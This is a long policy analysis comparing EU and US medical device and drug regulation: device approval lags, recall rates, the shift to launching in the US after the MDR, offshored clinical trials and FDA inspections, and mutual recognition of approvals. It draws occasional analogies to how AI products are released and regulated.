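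## What happened when medical devices could enter Europe with less evidence?

Until 2021, a company with a new high-risk medical device, such as an artificial heart valve, could usually sell it in the European Union years before it could sell it in the United States, because the EU required less evidence. The EU was also one of the world's most profitable markets, so companies could launch early under weaker review without giving up much income.

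Grennan and Town (2020) observe in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* that device manufacturers typically entered Europe well before the FDA approved their products. Many of these manufacturers were American, so the usual preference for launching at home can't explain why they entered Europe first.

### What each side required

To sell a device in the EU, a company needs a CE mark. For a high-risk device, it must first get a certificate from a notified body. Notified bodies are organisations, often private, that member states designate to assess products. Under the old rules there were more than 70 of them. A company could choose any that covered its type of device, and a certificate from one let it sell in every member state.

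The manufacturer also paid the notified body's fees, so a body that asked difficult questions could lose business to a more lenient one. *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices* quotes an email in which a notified body said it worked on behalf of the manufacturer and considered the clinical data commercially sensitive.

The notified body judged whether a device performed "as intended" and was likely to be safe, according to Medical Xpress' *Medical device regulation in the EU and US needs urgent reform* (2016). For example, the maker of a plug for a pouch in the heart where blood clots form had to show that the plug sealed the pouch safely, but not that it reduced strokes.

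The FDA required evidence of effectiveness as well as safety for the highest-risk devices, usually from clinical trials. Congress had given it this power in 1976, after a contraceptive called the Dalkon Shield injured several thousand women. The European rules, which dated from 1993, were part of an effort to create a single market for many kinds of product, including toys and pressure vessels. The EU had struggled to agree on common rules for food and drugs, and it wanted a quicker method.

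However, American review was not strict for every device. Kramer, Xu and Kesselheim (2012) explain in *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States* that most moderate-risk devices and some high-risk ones used a route called 510(k). Under 510(k), a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, generally without a clinical trial. Even for heart devices that took the strictest route between 2000 and 2007, only 27% of the supporting studies assigned patients to treatments at random.

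### Europe's head start

Europe's lead was longest where its requirements differed most from American ones. Kramer and colleagues cite Gollaher and Goodall's comparison of devices from 12 companies. For 46 devices that needed full FDA approval, the EU was about three years ahead. For devices that used 510(k), the lead was about four months, and by 2010 it had fallen to 18 days. When the FDA asked for no new clinical data, it cleared more than half of the products before Europe did.

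The comparison used a convenience sample of companies, and Kramer and colleagues warn that its unclear methods may favour the industry's view. But if language, prices or distribution had determined where companies released devices first, Europe should have had a similar lead for both kinds of device.

Of seven devices that the FDA rejected between 2002 and 2007, five had received European approval, on average almost five years earlier. The FDA's reasons included badly designed studies, missing data and results that were not statistically significant. The makers of those five devices were already selling in Europe when the FDA made its decisions, so they had not moved there in response to a rejection.

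*Contrasting clinical evidence for market authorisation of cardio-vascular devices* (Wild, Erdös and Zechmeister, 2014) examined 27 devices with CE marks for ten heart and blood vessel treatments. Seven had American approval, received three to seven years after their CE marks. For four others, the FDA had refused approval, or the American trial or application had stopped over doubts about safety or effectiveness.

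One of the four was Symplicity, a catheter that treats high blood pressure by destroying nerves around the kidneys. It received a CE mark in 2008 based on a safety study, but in 2014 it failed the main test of effectiveness in a 535-patient trial for American approval. Another was Watchman, a plug for the heart pouch described above. The FDA turned it down in 2009 over safety concerns, four years after its first CE mark.

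American regulators approved Watchman in 2015, after further trials, and a redesigned Symplicity in 2023, so the early failures did not prove that the treatments were useless. But European patients had been receiving these treatments for years before anyone had good evidence that they worked.

### Recalls and safety alerts

Devices approved first in Europe were associated with more safety problems later. Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues (2016), in *Comparison of Rates of Safety Issues and Reporting of Trial Outcomes*, followed 309 new heart, orthopaedic and neurological devices that received CE marks between 2005 and 2010. Of these, 206 were also approved in the US, 129 of them (63%) after EU approval.

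| Where the device was approved first | Devices | Devices with a safety alert or recall |
|---|---|---|
| EU | 232 | 62 (27%) |
| United States | 77 | 11 (14%) |

Of the 232 devices in the first row, 103 did not receive American approval during the study, so the raw percentages are not limited to devices that both regulators accepted.

Hwang and colleagues also calculated a hazard ratio to compare how quickly safety alerts occurred in the two groups. After they adjusted for time, type of device, regulatory route and company size, the ratio was 2.9. Among devices that had gone equally long without an alert, those approved first in the EU were thus nearly three times as likely to have one in the following month. The calculation had a separate variable for the 103 devices approved only in the EU, so those devices should not account for the result.

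The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 6.2, so the true difference could be modest or very large. The interval is wide partly because only 11 of the devices approved first in the United States had an alert. Five more would have raised the share with alerts from 14% to 21%.

A lenient review could produce this pattern by letting more faulty devices through. Companies' launch choices could also explain some of the difference, if they sent their weaker devices to Europe first because they expected the FDA to object. A third possibility is that the most novel devices went to Europe first and would have had more problems anywhere. The study can't separate these explanations.

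Safety alerts are also an imperfect measure of harm, since an alert may concern a few patients or thousands. Stricter review would not prevent all of them. Kramer and colleagues cite an estimate that 45% of high-risk European recalls resulted from problems that arose before the device went on sale. A review before launch might not have caught the problems behind the rest.

Others disagree about whether Europe was less safe. Grennan and Town describe reports by the Boston Consulting Group that found no difference in recalls between the two markets for devices sold in both. The FDA responded by citing 12 devices that Europe had approved but the FDA had not. Four had caused significant harm to patients, and the FDA said the other eight would not have met its standard for effectiveness. But the FDA chose these cases while defending its own system, so they do not show how common such failures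 were.

The FDA approved orthopaedic devices faster than Europe did in the data from Hwang and colleagues, according to OrthoBuzz (2016), a blog for orthopaedic surgeons.

### What European doctors learned from American trials

When review is light, doctors must choose between products without knowing how well they work. Grennan and Town studied this less visible drawback using coronary stents, small mesh tubes that hold open narrowed heart arteries. Their data cover monthly stent use and prices from 2004 to 2013 in 372 American hospitals and 416 hospitals in France, Germany, Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom.

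European doctors had far more stents to choose from, with 39 models on sale in an average month compared with 11 in the United States. Models sold in both markets reached Europe an average of ten months earlier, or 17 months earlier for the more advanced stents that release a drug. Of the models sold in Europe, 81% never reached the United States, and these made up 23% of the stents European hospitals used.

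But Europeans also had less evidence. Only about 20% of the stents sold in Europe had a published trial before they went on sale there, compared with about 86% in the United States. In the published trials, the median number of patients was 280 before European entry and 1,313 before American entry. If 8% of patients in a trial needed a repeat operation, a trial of 280 could place the true rate between about 5% and 11%, while a trial of 1,313 would narrow the range to about 6.5% to 9.5%.

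Grennan and Town then compared stents on sale in Europe that were undergoing trials for American approval with stents that were not. Doctors used the stents in trials more from the time they entered the European market. But demand was at first about equally variable in both groups, which suggests that doctors were about equally uncertain about them. As the American trials continued, European demand for the stents in trials rose and became steadier. Demand for the other stents did not rise or become steadier.

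Use of the stents probably became steadier because European doctors followed the American results, which researchers presented at conferences while the trials were still running. If companies had chosen better stents for the trials, that would explain why doctors used them more from the start, but not why their use became steadier.

European doctors learned almost nothing about stent quality from ordinary use. Grennan and Town were not surprised, because nobody systematically collected data linking each stent to the patient's outcome. An early launch therefore doesn't produce useful safety information by itself, as Microsoft's unread complaints from India also showed. European patients took the early risk, but much of the useful information came from trials the American regulator required.

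### How much is early access worth?

The main argument for Europe's approach is that waiting also harms patients. A patient with a narrowed artery who could benefit from a better stent this year may be too ill for it to help next year. Some useful products may also never reach the market because their makers can't afford the trials that stricter rules require.

In Grennan and Town's model, a longer trial makes doctors less likely to choose a poor stent, but it delays every new product and reduces the number that companies find worth launching. They cite an industry estimate that trials cost $1.6 million a month. At that rate, 16 more months would cost a manufacturer about $26 million.

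Welfare here means the benefits to patients and hospitals, minus what they pay, plus the manufacturers' profits. On this measure, Europe would have gained 3–7% by requiring more testing before sale. The best policy would have required trials at least 16 or 17 months longer than Europe did, and American policy was statistically indistinguishable from the best one.

Europe also benefited from the FDA's stricter testing requirements. If the FDA had required as little testing as Europe did, European patients, hospitals and companies would have been 6.4% worse off, because the American trials that informed European doctors would have shrunk.

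These results may not apply to other devices, and Grennan and Town advise caution in a summary for LSE's business blog. Doctors already had good stents, so patients lost relatively little by waiting for a new one. In the model, the best trial length is shorter when existing treatments are worse, which suggests that a patient with no other treatment has more to gain from early access. The study also does not test different safety standards, because both markets required evidence of safety and differed mainly in the evidence of effectiveness they required. It leaves out any effect of stricter rules on what companies choose to invent.

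Collecting better data after launch could reduce the conflict between access and evidence. If data from ordinary use were as informative as a trial and cost nothing extra, the model predicts a gain of 15–18%, more than twice the most Europe could have gained from longer trials. This is an extreme case because doctors do not assign stents at random, but it suggests that Europe lost a lot by not tracking the first patients to receive new stents.

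### Companies turn to the United States

In 2017 the EU adopted the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), which required more clinical data on high-risk devices before and after sale. It took effect in mid-2021. Companies soon reported that they no longer preferred to start in Europe.

The consultancy BCG and the University of California, Los Angeles, surveyed more than 100 senior executives. Johnson, McCaney and colleagues report in *For Cutting-Edge Innovations, the US Pulls Ahead of the EU* that 89% of companies would put American approval first from then on. Of the companies that had already obtained CE marks, 23% said they would apply in Japan and China before the EU.

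The executives' views of the two systems had largely reversed. In a 2010 industry survey described by Kramer and colleagues, 85% called the European process predictable and 22% said the same of the FDA's. In the later survey, according to MedTech Dive, 22% called the European process for standard devices predictable, compared with 62% for the American one. The surveys asked different people, and Kramer and colleagues considered the earlier one poorly done, but the difference in respondents alone is unlikely to explain such a large reversal.

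For *IVDR & MDR Survey Results 2024* (2024), the trade association MedTech Europe asked 138 device manufacturers and 73 makers of diagnostic tests where they preferred to seek their first approval before and after the new rules applied. Diagnostic tests have their own new law, which is similar to the one for devices.

| Type of company | EU first, before | EU first, after | Fall in percentage points | Fall relative to the earlier share |
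|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large device makers | 72% | 39% | 33 | 46% |
| Small and medium device makers | 77% | 58% | 19 | 25% |
| Large diagnostics makers | 85% | 45% | 40 | 47% |
| Small and medium diagnostics makers | 92% | 80% | 12 | 13% |

MedTech Europe writes that the share of large device makers choosing the EU "dropped by 33%", but it means 33 percentage points, which was a fall of almost half. Among the same companies, the share choosing the United States rose from 14% to 44%.

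The survey included 64 large device makers, so the fall represents about 21 companies. All 64 were recalling in 2024 what they had preferred before 2021, and they reported preferences, not launch dates. They also stood to benefit from looser rules, which MedTech Europe was campaigning for. It presented the same figures to EU regulators in October 2024, alongside its demands for reform, in *European Regulations on Medical Technologies*.

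### Was the new law the reason?

Despite these weaknesses, the shift is the strongest evidence that the burden of review can determine where companies launch first. As with the American drug lag, companies' choices changed after the rules did, but this time the same companies described their preferences before and after the change in rules. The formula for early launches also predicts the direction of the shift, because a longer European review removed the head start that Europe had offered. Large companies moved most, probably because they could more easily afford to enter the United States.

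Other things changed at the same time:

- The FDA had set out to make the United States the first choice for new devices. According to MedTech Dive, 75% of respondents believed that its programme for breakthrough devices would get products to patients sooner.
- Brexit took the United Kingdom out of the EU market, and European health systems were pressing companies to lower their prices. Johnson and colleagues mention both as reasons the EU became less attractive.
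- Notified bodies could not keep up with the work. A&O Shearman's *Medical devices* explains that the EU extended the deadlines for moving older devices to the new rules several times because of these bottlenecks.

Bottlenecks complicate the explanation because they slow review without making it stricter. Device makers told MedTech Europe that a notified body took almost 22 months on average to assess a device's technical documents. Only about half of assessment time was spent on the review itself, and the rest went on earlier steps or on issuing the certificate. However, notified bodies and manufacturers disagree significantly about how long certification takes.

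Stricter evidence requirements mattered too. Half of the device makers in the survey said that a notified body's objections to their clinical evidence had significantly delayed or ended at least one application. The most common obstacle was uncertainty about what evidence the notified body expected. A company can plan for a demanding trial if it knows what the regulator will accept, but planning is harder when the requirement may change during the review.

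This helps explain why companies turned to the United States, which still required trials for the highest-risk devices, rather than seeking the weakest review available. Once Europe asked for more evidence and took longer to assess it, American approval gave companies access to a very large market through a process they found more predictable.

The American advantage was less secure for devices that run on AI. Johnson and colleagues found that 64% of American respondents thought the FDA was handling digital technology well, while only 34% of European respondents said the same of their own authorities. But only a third of respondents considered the FDA's process for digital products predictable, according to MedTech Dive.

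### The EU's attempt to win companies back

Some companies have also taken products off the European market. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, describes a study for the EU in which 69% of large companies and 13% of small and medium ones said they had cut their range of devices there because of the new rules. European patients once received many devices early, but they may now wait for new ones and lose some older ones.

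On 16 December 2025, the European Commission proposed simplifying the EU's medical device rules. The changes would set time limits for assessments, according to Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic* (2025). EU Reporter's *EU moves to fix failing medical and in vitro device rules* (2025) gives the Commission's estimate that the changes would save €3.3 billion a year.

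The proposal followed an official evaluation of the existing rules. Amand-Eeckhout (2026), writing for the European Parliament's research service, reports that the evaluation concluded the rules had caused unnecessary costs and delays in patients' access to devices. Crowell & Moring's *European Commission proposes simplifying the rules on EU medical and in vitro* notes that the evaluation also found the rules had improved safety and performance.

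The European Parliament's health committee has kept most of the proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos de productos* reported in late November 2026 that the full Parliament would vote in December.

If the reform becomes law and speeds up EU assessments without reducing the evidence required, it may help to show why companies stopped launching there first. If they return, delay was probably their main objection. If they keep launching first in the United States, the evidence requirements or the attractions of the American market probably mattered more.

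## Why do clinical trials move abroad, and what do regulators demand of the results?

Hundreds or thousands of people have usually taken a new drug in clinical trials before a company chooses where to sell it first. Companies choose trial locations separately, so a company can test a drug on people in Peru, sell it in the United States and never offer it to Peruvians. An early AI release is also more like testing a drug than selling one.

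Drug trials have three phases. Phase 1 tests the drug's safety and finds a suitable dose in a small group, usually of healthy volunteers. Phase 2 tests whether the drug works in patients with the disease, and Phase 3 tests it in a larger group. Phase 1 volunteers have the most to lose from weak review, because few people have taken the drug before and those who are healthy have no illness it could treat.

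### Why companies test drugs abroad

Companies move trials abroad to save money and time. Bollyky (2026) told Congress in *Maintaining America's Leadership in Biomedical Innovation* that early trials in China run three to five times faster than American ones, at one-third to one-half of the cost. One reason is that specialised Chinese hospitals can enrol hundreds of patients at a single site. In the drug trials that supported American approvals in 2008, the average American site enrolled eight people. At that rate, a trial of 400 people needs 50 sites, each with its own staff and contract.

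Companies also look for patients who have not taken other drugs for their disease, because earlier treatment can obscure a new drug's effect. Such patients are easier to find where medicine is scarce or expensive. But a patient who can't get any other treatment may feel unable to refuse a trial, which makes consent less free. Some countries also require a local trial before they let a company sell a drug there.

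A lighter approval process for early trials also attracts sponsors, and it is the only attraction that amounts to regulatory arbitrage. Its effect is hard to isolate because countries that approve trials quickly often also recruit participants quickly and charge less.

### How much testing happens outside the United States

Foreign testing was already normal by 2008. *Challenges to FDA's Ability to Monitor and Inspect Foreign Clinical Trials* (2010), an audit by the US health department's Office of Inspector General, found foreign trial data in 80% of the applications that the FDA approved in 2008. The audit also cites a 2009 New England Journal of Medicine article by Glickman and colleagues, which found that the 20 largest American drug companies ran a third of their trials entirely abroad.

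| Drugs approved in the US | Trial participants outside the US |
|---|---|
| Fiscal year 2008 | 78% |
| 2015–2019 | Nearly two-thirds |
| 2025, cancer | 80% |
| 2025, heart, blood, kidney and endocrine diseases | 80% |
| 2025, autoimmune, inflammatory and lung diseases | 76% |

The 2015–2019 figure comes from ACRP's *FDA Report Highlights Importance of Clinical Trial Participants Outside United States* (2020), and the 2025 figures come from FDA's *Drug Trials Snapshots Summary Report 2025*. The rows don't show a consistent trend. One Swedish trial with almost 83,000 participants inflated the 2008 figure. Excluding vaccines and other biological products lowers that figure to 57%.

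Much of this testing also took place under serious regulators. In 2008, Western Europe supplied 58% of the foreign participants. Another 26% came from Central and South America, which had only 7% of the foreign sites, so sites there were unusually large.

The FDA approves some drugs that were tested almost entirely abroad. For five of the 46 new drugs it approved in 2025, fewer than 5% of the participants in the main trials were in the United States. Kloc, Lukomska and colleagues also found five such approvals in 2023 (*Acceptance of Clinical Studies Conducted in Nonus Settings by the FDA*).

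### Few foreign sites get an inspection

The FDA inspected 1.9% of the American clinical trial sites used for its 2008 approvals and 0.7% of the foreign ones. It visited 20 of the 72 countries where companies had run trials. Peru had the fourth-largest number of participants, over 13,000, but the agency inspected no sites there.

FDA officials told the auditors that inspectors generally had one week for a foreign visit, including travel, and struggled to get visas and translators. An inspection cost about $40,000. Without an inspection, FDA reviewers relied mainly on the company's assurance that it had followed the rules.

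The FDA has also inspected few trials in China in recent years. Bollyky cites a study of 2,732 FDA inspections of trials between 2016 and July 2023, of which 2,541 took place in the United States and 20 in China. Many Chinese trials never support an American application, so these numbers do not give the share of relevant Chinese sites that the FDA visited. But with so few inspections, the agency could have had little first-hand knowledge of trials in the country that was becoming America's main rival in drug testing.

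The FDA's research inspections have since increased, from about 650 in fiscal 2021 to more than 1,000 in fiscal 2024, according to Hogan Lovells' *FDA BIMO inspection trends*. These counts include American sites and laboratories.

### Pfizer's trial in Kano

The best-known dispute over a foreign trial concerns trovafloxacin, an antibiotic that Pfizer sold as Trovan. During a meningitis epidemic in 1996, a Pfizer team enrolled about 200 sick children at a hospital in Kano, in northern Nigeria. Half received trovafloxacin and half received ceftriaxone, an established antibiotic. Five children died in the trovafloxacin group and six in the ceftriaxone group. Others survived with deafness, blindness or brain damage.

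Families later said that Pfizer had not told them the drug was experimental, or that the charity Médecins Sans Frontières was offering standard treatment free at the same hospital. Pfizer said that nurses had explained the trial in the local language and that parents had agreed orally. The company also had a letter recording approval by the hospital's ethics committee. Nigerian doctors told the Washington Post that the hospital had no such committee at the time, and that someone had written the letter later and backdated it.

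In January 2009, a US federal appeals court, the Second Circuit, allowed the families to sue Pfizer in American courts for experimenting on their children without consent. Pfizer settled with Kano state that year for $75 million, including up to $35 million for participants, and settled the families' American lawsuits in 2011. It denied wrongdoing throughout. *Globalized Clinical Trials and Informed Consent* (Annas, 2009) argued that the global spread of trials called for more effective rules to protect participants and scientific integrity.

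The deaths do not show that trovafloxacin was more dangerous than the standard drug. Five of the 100 children given trovafloxacin died, compared with six of the 100 given the standard drug. Those results are compatible with a true death rate on trovafloxacin from about seven percentage points lower to about five points higher. The survivors' injuries don't show it either, because meningitis also causes deafness and brain damage.

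The numbers also don't show that trovafloxacin was as good as ceftriaxone. The families alleged that Pfizer gave the comparison group too little ceftriaxone, which would have made trovafloxacin look better than it was. Pfizer maintained that the dose was adequate.

The FDA approved trovafloxacin for adults only, and restricted its use in 1999 after reports of liver failure. A trial of 100 children was far too small to reveal such a rare harm. The serious complaint against Pfizer concerns consent and ethical approval, and applies whether or not the children recovered.

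Kano's epidemic was also an obvious attraction, because one on that scale would have been almost impossible to find in the United States. Weak oversight may have mattered more to how Pfizer ran the trial than to why it went there.

### How American rules treat foreign results

American law lets a company test a drug abroad without asking the FDA, but the FDA decides afterwards whether the results count.

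Before a trial in the United States, a company submits an investigational new drug application, or IND, which exempts it from the ban on shipping unapproved drugs across state lines. The FDA has 30 days to examine the plan and can stop the trial. A trial held entirely abroad needs no IND. Two federal regulations then control the use of its results. Section 312.120 covers foreign trials run without an IND, and section 314.106 covers applications that rely on foreign data alone. In outline, they work as follows:

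1. The company runs the trial under the host country's law. The FDA may not know that the trial exists.
2. The company submits the results to support either a later American trial or an application to sell the drug. It also supplies much of what an IND would have contained, such as the investigators' qualifications and a summary of the trial plan.
3. The FDA considers whether qualified people designed and ran the study properly and followed good clinical practice. Under this international standard, an independent ethics committee must approve the trial before it starts and keep reviewing it, and participants must freely give informed consent.
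4. If the FDA thinks an inspection necessary, it must be able to check the data at the site.
5. If the application contains only foreign data, the company must also show that the results apply to American patients and American medical practice, and that the investigators have recognised competence.
6. The FDA judges the drug's safety and effectiveness as it would for any other application.

A study that breaks the conditions in section 312.120 cannot support an approval, but the FDA will still examine its data. A company can't use a badly run trial to prove that its drug is safe, but it must still address any patient deaths in that trial.

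Instead of refusing at the fifth step, the FDA could require a new study in the United States or ask the company to add American patients to an existing one, according to Morgan Lewis' *Key Considerations for Foreign Clinical Trials When Looking Abroad for Product Development* (2025).

### Sintilimab, tested only in China

Sintilimab, a drug that helps the immune system attack tumours, became the best-known test of the fifth step. The Chinese company Innovent and its American partner Eli Lilly asked the FDA to approve it for a common type of lung cancer. Their main evidence was a trial of 397 patients, all in China. Patients who took sintilimab with chemotherapy went a median of 8.9 months before their cancer grew or they died, compared with 5.0 months for those who had chemotherapy with a placebo.

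The FDA mainly questioned whether this result was useful to Americans. Patients from a single country might differ from American patients in ways that affect how well the drug works. American doctors were also combining chemotherapy with a similar drug, pembrolizumab, which helped patients live longer. The Chinese trial compared sintilimab with chemotherapy alone, so it did not show whether Americans would do as well on sintilimab as on their usual treatment. The trial's main measure was how long the cancer stayed under control, but the FDA wanted evidence about survival.

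In February 2022, the FDA's cancer advisers voted 14 to 1 that the companies should run further trials before the agency made a final decision. The FDA rejected the application the next month and recommended a trial in several countries against the standard treatment. The decision mattered to other companies because at least four new drugs under FDA review had main trials that took place only in China, according to an earlier count in Citeline's *US FDA's Foreign Data Policy Faces Its Greatest Test*.

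The FDA has not always refused single-country data from China, although Bollyky describes the vote as a rejection of such data. In April 2025 it approved penpulimab, a related drug, for nasopharyngeal cancer, which starts behind the nose. Of the 421 participants in its main trials, 98% were Asian and 1% were in the United States. Goodwin's *FDA Sharpens Its Pencil and Oversight Tools on Global Clinical Trial Data* (2026) notes that FDA staff inspected investigators in China, including three from a Phase 2 trial that took place only there.

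This cancer is rare in the United States and much more common in southern China, so an American trial would have been slow to enroll patients, and American patients had fewer good alternatives. The FDA seems to have given less weight to where the evidence came from than to whether American patients needed the drug and whether the agency could verify the data.

Innovent tested sintilimab in China, its home country, so it did not go abroad to escape the FDA. Patients in China were already using the drug, and the FDA's refusal to approve it did not change that. The refusal meant that the companies could not use their Chinese evidence to enter the American market.

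### Early trials in Australia and China

Sintilimab's main trial was a late one. The current argument in Washington is mostly about Phase 1.

*Operation TrialBlazer* (2026), the US health department's plan to bring early trials back, reports that a trial in Australia can begin within 70 days of the final trial plan. Under the Australian scheme, an ethics committee approves the trial and the company notifies the regulator, which can still inspect it. China requires companies to commit to starting within 12 weeks of applying.

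An investigational new drug (IND) application to the FDA takes effect after 30 days, which the department calls comparable to China and Australia. American companies lose more time before and after the FDA's review. Ethics review and hospital contracts can add as much as 13 months, and an average of 380 days passes between a company's request for a preliminary meeting with the FDA and its IND application.

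By the department's definition, the 380 days in the United States end when the company applies, and companies spend much of that time preparing their own data. Critics of the FDA sometimes misread the figure as the time until a trial gets the go-ahead. Cooley's *HHS and Congress Push to Streamline and Onshore Clinical Trials* (2026) reports that Martin Makary, then the head of the FDA, compared it on that basis with 220 days in China.

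Some of the preparation for a first trial in humans is unnecessary. The department admits that the FDA has not explained clearly what it needs, so companies run extra studies in case the FDA requires them. The department believes that clearer requirements could save six to twelve months. A company that goes to Australia to avoid those extra studies may therefore be skipping work that the FDA itself considers useless, and its volunteers may be no worse protected.

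Weak review is a more plausible reason to test some gene and cell therapies in China, where doctors have more flexibility to start their own trials. The department concedes that this flexibility has drawbacks for oversight and quality. In 2026, after reports of three deaths in separate Chinese gene therapy trials, two members of Congress asked the FDA to reject Chinese data unless the agency had recently audited the site, according to BioSpace's *FDA Raises Bar for Foreign Site Inspections as China Trials Surge*. The deaths alone do not show that lighter review was to blame, because gene therapy is dangerous under strict review too.

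### Have the trials really moved?

China's share of new clinical trials rose from 1% in 2009 to about 30% in 2024, Bollyky told Congress. Much of the growth comes from Chinese companies that test their own drugs at home, so the rise does not by itself mean that American research has left for China.

*Ethical Challenges of Developing New Drugs Overseas*, an article in the patient newsletter Worst Pills, Best Pills, cites a study of early drug development worldwide. The American share of programmes fell from 48.2% in 2015 to 37.4% in 2024, while China's rose from 8.0% to 32.3%. Because the total grew from 10,417 programmes to 18,999, the number that began in the United States still rose, from about 5,000 to about 7,100. The number that began in China rose from about 800 to about 6,100.

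American companies can benefit from lighter review in China without moving trials there, by waiting for a Chinese company to test a drug and then buying the rights. In 2025, global companies spent more than $137 billion on licences for drugs and other assets based in China, according to the department's plan. The buyer did not have to choose where the first trial took place, but it still acquires evidence from people whom American rules did not protect.

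### The American response

The United States is trying to make it easier to run early trials at home and riskier to rely on foreign data. In September 2026 the FDA launched a pilot that lets research institutions help companies prepare their first human trials while the agency reviews the application in parts. It has also proposed halving the application fee, starting in October 2027, for drugs with a Phase 1 trial based in the United States.

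In a statement published on 2 September, four senior FDA officials promised more inspections of foreign trials, including Phase 1 trials, and said they would publish more of what inspectors find. They were especially worried about countries where political conditions make it hard to know whether participants consented freely. Audits had uncovered invented participants, false laboratory results and hidden side effects. The officials advised companies relying on data from sites the FDA could not inspect to "think again".

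Inspectors may have difficulty getting access to trial sites. Goodwin explains that some sites admit them only if the FDA signs agreements it cannot accept, such as statements of political principle unrelated to the inspection. In November, the House Select Committee on the CCP's *FDA Blocked from Inspecting Clinical Trial Site at a Chinese Military Hospital* (2026) drew attention to one failed inspection.

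### The destination market sets the value of the evidence

The FDA has no power over a hospital in Shanghai and can't license a trial there, but it can reject the results, which makes them worthless in the market where the company most wants to sell. Suppose a company can run a Phase 1 trial for $5 million abroad instead of $12 million in the United States, saving $7 million. If the FDA rejects the results, the company must repeat the trial for $12 million and loses another $60 million in profit because the drug arrives late. Testing abroad then pays only if the company thinks the chance of rejection is below about 10%. The FDA can discourage testing abroad by inspecting more often, which raises that chance.

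This also gives companies a reason to treat foreign participants properly, since a missing consent form in Lima could delay a US launch. But the incentive depends on a real chance of inspection, which the inspection figures make doubtful.

The FDA's review also comes late because, as Bollyky points out, participants have already taken the drug by the time the agency first learns of an overseas trial. Most drugs that enter Phase 1 never reach the market, and a company that abandons a drug after a careless foreign trial never submits an application for the FDA to reject.

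A foreign trial can be useful to a company even if the FDA doesn't accept the results as proof. For example, the company can test three compounds abroad to learn which is most promising, then run a proper American trial on that one alone.

### What would the equivalent be for AI?

AI developers often run early tests just to gain this private knowledge. They can retrain a model on users' conversations within days. Microsoft did not need any regulator to accept what it learned from its chatbot test in India.

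AI medical products that need approval are an exception. A company that tests a diagnostic system abroad still has to persuade the regulator that the results are reliable and apply to patients in the regulator's country. The head of the FDA's device centre was one of the four officials who signed the September statement.

For other AI products, a regulator could adopt some of the conditions in section 312.120. Where a law requires a developer to report a model's risks, the regulator could disregard evidence from a foreign test unless users knew they were taking part, the developer recorded any harm to them, and inspectors could examine the logs. It could also ask whether the results apply in its own country, as the FDA did with sintilimab. A chatbot that is safe for English-speaking students in Bangalore may still give dangerous advice to a teenager in Ohio.

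Such conditions would stop the developer from citing the test as evidence of safety, but it could still use the data to improve the product. To remove that benefit, a regulator would have to restrict the use of the data itself. The US Federal Trade Commission did something similar in 2021, when its settlement with the photo app company Everalbum required the company to delete algorithms developed from users' photos. However, Everalbum had allegedly deceived its users. A regulator would have weaker grounds for such an order if a foreign test was legal where it happened, and would also have to establish which parts of a model came from the test.

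## Does recognising another country's approval remove the incentive or add to it?

When the FDA accepts results from a foreign trial, it still decides for itself whether to approve the drug. Some governments go further and accept another country's approval. A company then needs to satisfy only one regulator to sell in several countries, so it has more to gain from choosing a lenient one.

### Four ways to use another country's work

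Governments can use each other's safety reviews in four main ways, from strongest to weakest:

| Form | Who decides | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic acceptance of approvals | The first country's regulator or accredited body | Nobody before the product goes on sale, though a country can act later if it proves dangerous |
| Acceptance of inspections or test results | Each country, using the other's findings about a factory or product | Each country |
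| Reliance | Each country, using the other's full assessment | Each country |
| Shared review | Each country, after the regulators divide or discuss the work | Each country |

Drug regulators rarely accept another regulator's decision automatically. Skerritt, Mayer and Francer (2025), in *Strengthening the Use of International Collaborative Regulatory Assessments and Regulatory Alignment*, found that among medium-sized and large regulators, only those of Mexico, the UK and New Zealand accept another regulator's decision at all. The British regulator can still refuse a drug approved elsewhere, so its scheme counts as reliance here, even though its name includes "recognition".

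### A three-country example

Suppose a company wants to sell an AI diagnostic tool in countries A, B and C. It would earn $10 million a month in A, $6 million in B and $0.5 million in C. The regulators in A and B take ten months to review a product and catch 90% of dangerous ones. C's regulator takes two months and catches 40%.

Without recognition, the company applies everywhere at once and can sell in C eight months before A and B. This head start is worth $4 million, and only people in C bear the early risk. If A and B accept C's approval automatically, the company can sell in all three countries after two months, and the eight extra months are worth $132 million. The chance that a dangerous tool enters A and B rises from 10% to 60%, and their regulators lose the chance to learn from eight months of use in C.

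Now suppose C adopts the same review as the others, which takes ten months and catches 90% of dangerous products. With recognition, the company can apply in any of the three countries and enter all of them on the same day, so it gains nothing by choosing one over another. People in C may benefit, because a company that would not have applied separately for such a small market can now sell there at little extra cost.

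If C's regulator became as accurate as the others but still finished in two months, companies would all apply there and nobody would be less safe. The danger comes from differences in standards rather than speed, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a fast regulator is efficient or careless. If C's regulator charges fees, recognition also gives it a reason to stay lenient, because companies that want to sell in A and B would now pay those fees to C.

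### Drug companies that choose the lead country

The EU requires a single central review for many new drugs, including those for cancer and diabetes. For most others, a company that wants to sell in several member states uses the mutual recognition procedure if one state has already approved the drug. The other states should then accept that state's assessment within 90 days. If no state has approved the drug, the company uses the decentralised procedure, in which it applies in several states at once and chooses one to lead the assessment.

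The other states can refuse only because of a "potential serious risk to public health". A disagreement goes first to a group of national regulators, which has 60 days to reach consensus. If it fails, the disagreement goes to the EU's scientific committee on medicines, and the European Commission then makes a decision that binds all the states.

*An analysis of marketing authorisation applications* (Ebbers, Langedijk and colleagues, 2015) examined the 10,392 procedures that ended between 2006 and 2013. Only 377 (3.6%) led to a formal referral, and 307 of those still ended in approval. A state that objected therefore usually had to accept the drug, although it may have won restrictions on the drug's use, which the study did not count. About 78% of the procedures concerned generic drugs, whose active ingredients regulators already knew well.

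The study contains hints, but no proof, that companies choose their regulators. Of the 54 referred applications with Denmark as lead state, 29 failed, compared with four of 81 for the Netherlands and none of 37 for Sweden. Danish regulators may have been more willing to pass weak applications. But the study doesn't give the total number of applications each country led, and a few batches of similar generics could explain the difference.

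Referred applications that failed also involved fewer countries, a median of 5.5 compared with 8 for those that succeeded. Ebbers and colleagues suggest that companies may apply only in selected states when they expect objections, or withdraw an application and resubmit it elsewhere. Sixteen companies answered their survey, reporting 208 procedures. In 20 of these, the applicant withdrew from at least one state, and in 19 of those 20 it won approval in the rest. Most withdrawals were for reasons other than safety, but a quarter of respondents said their company had withdrawn at least once over safety concerns.

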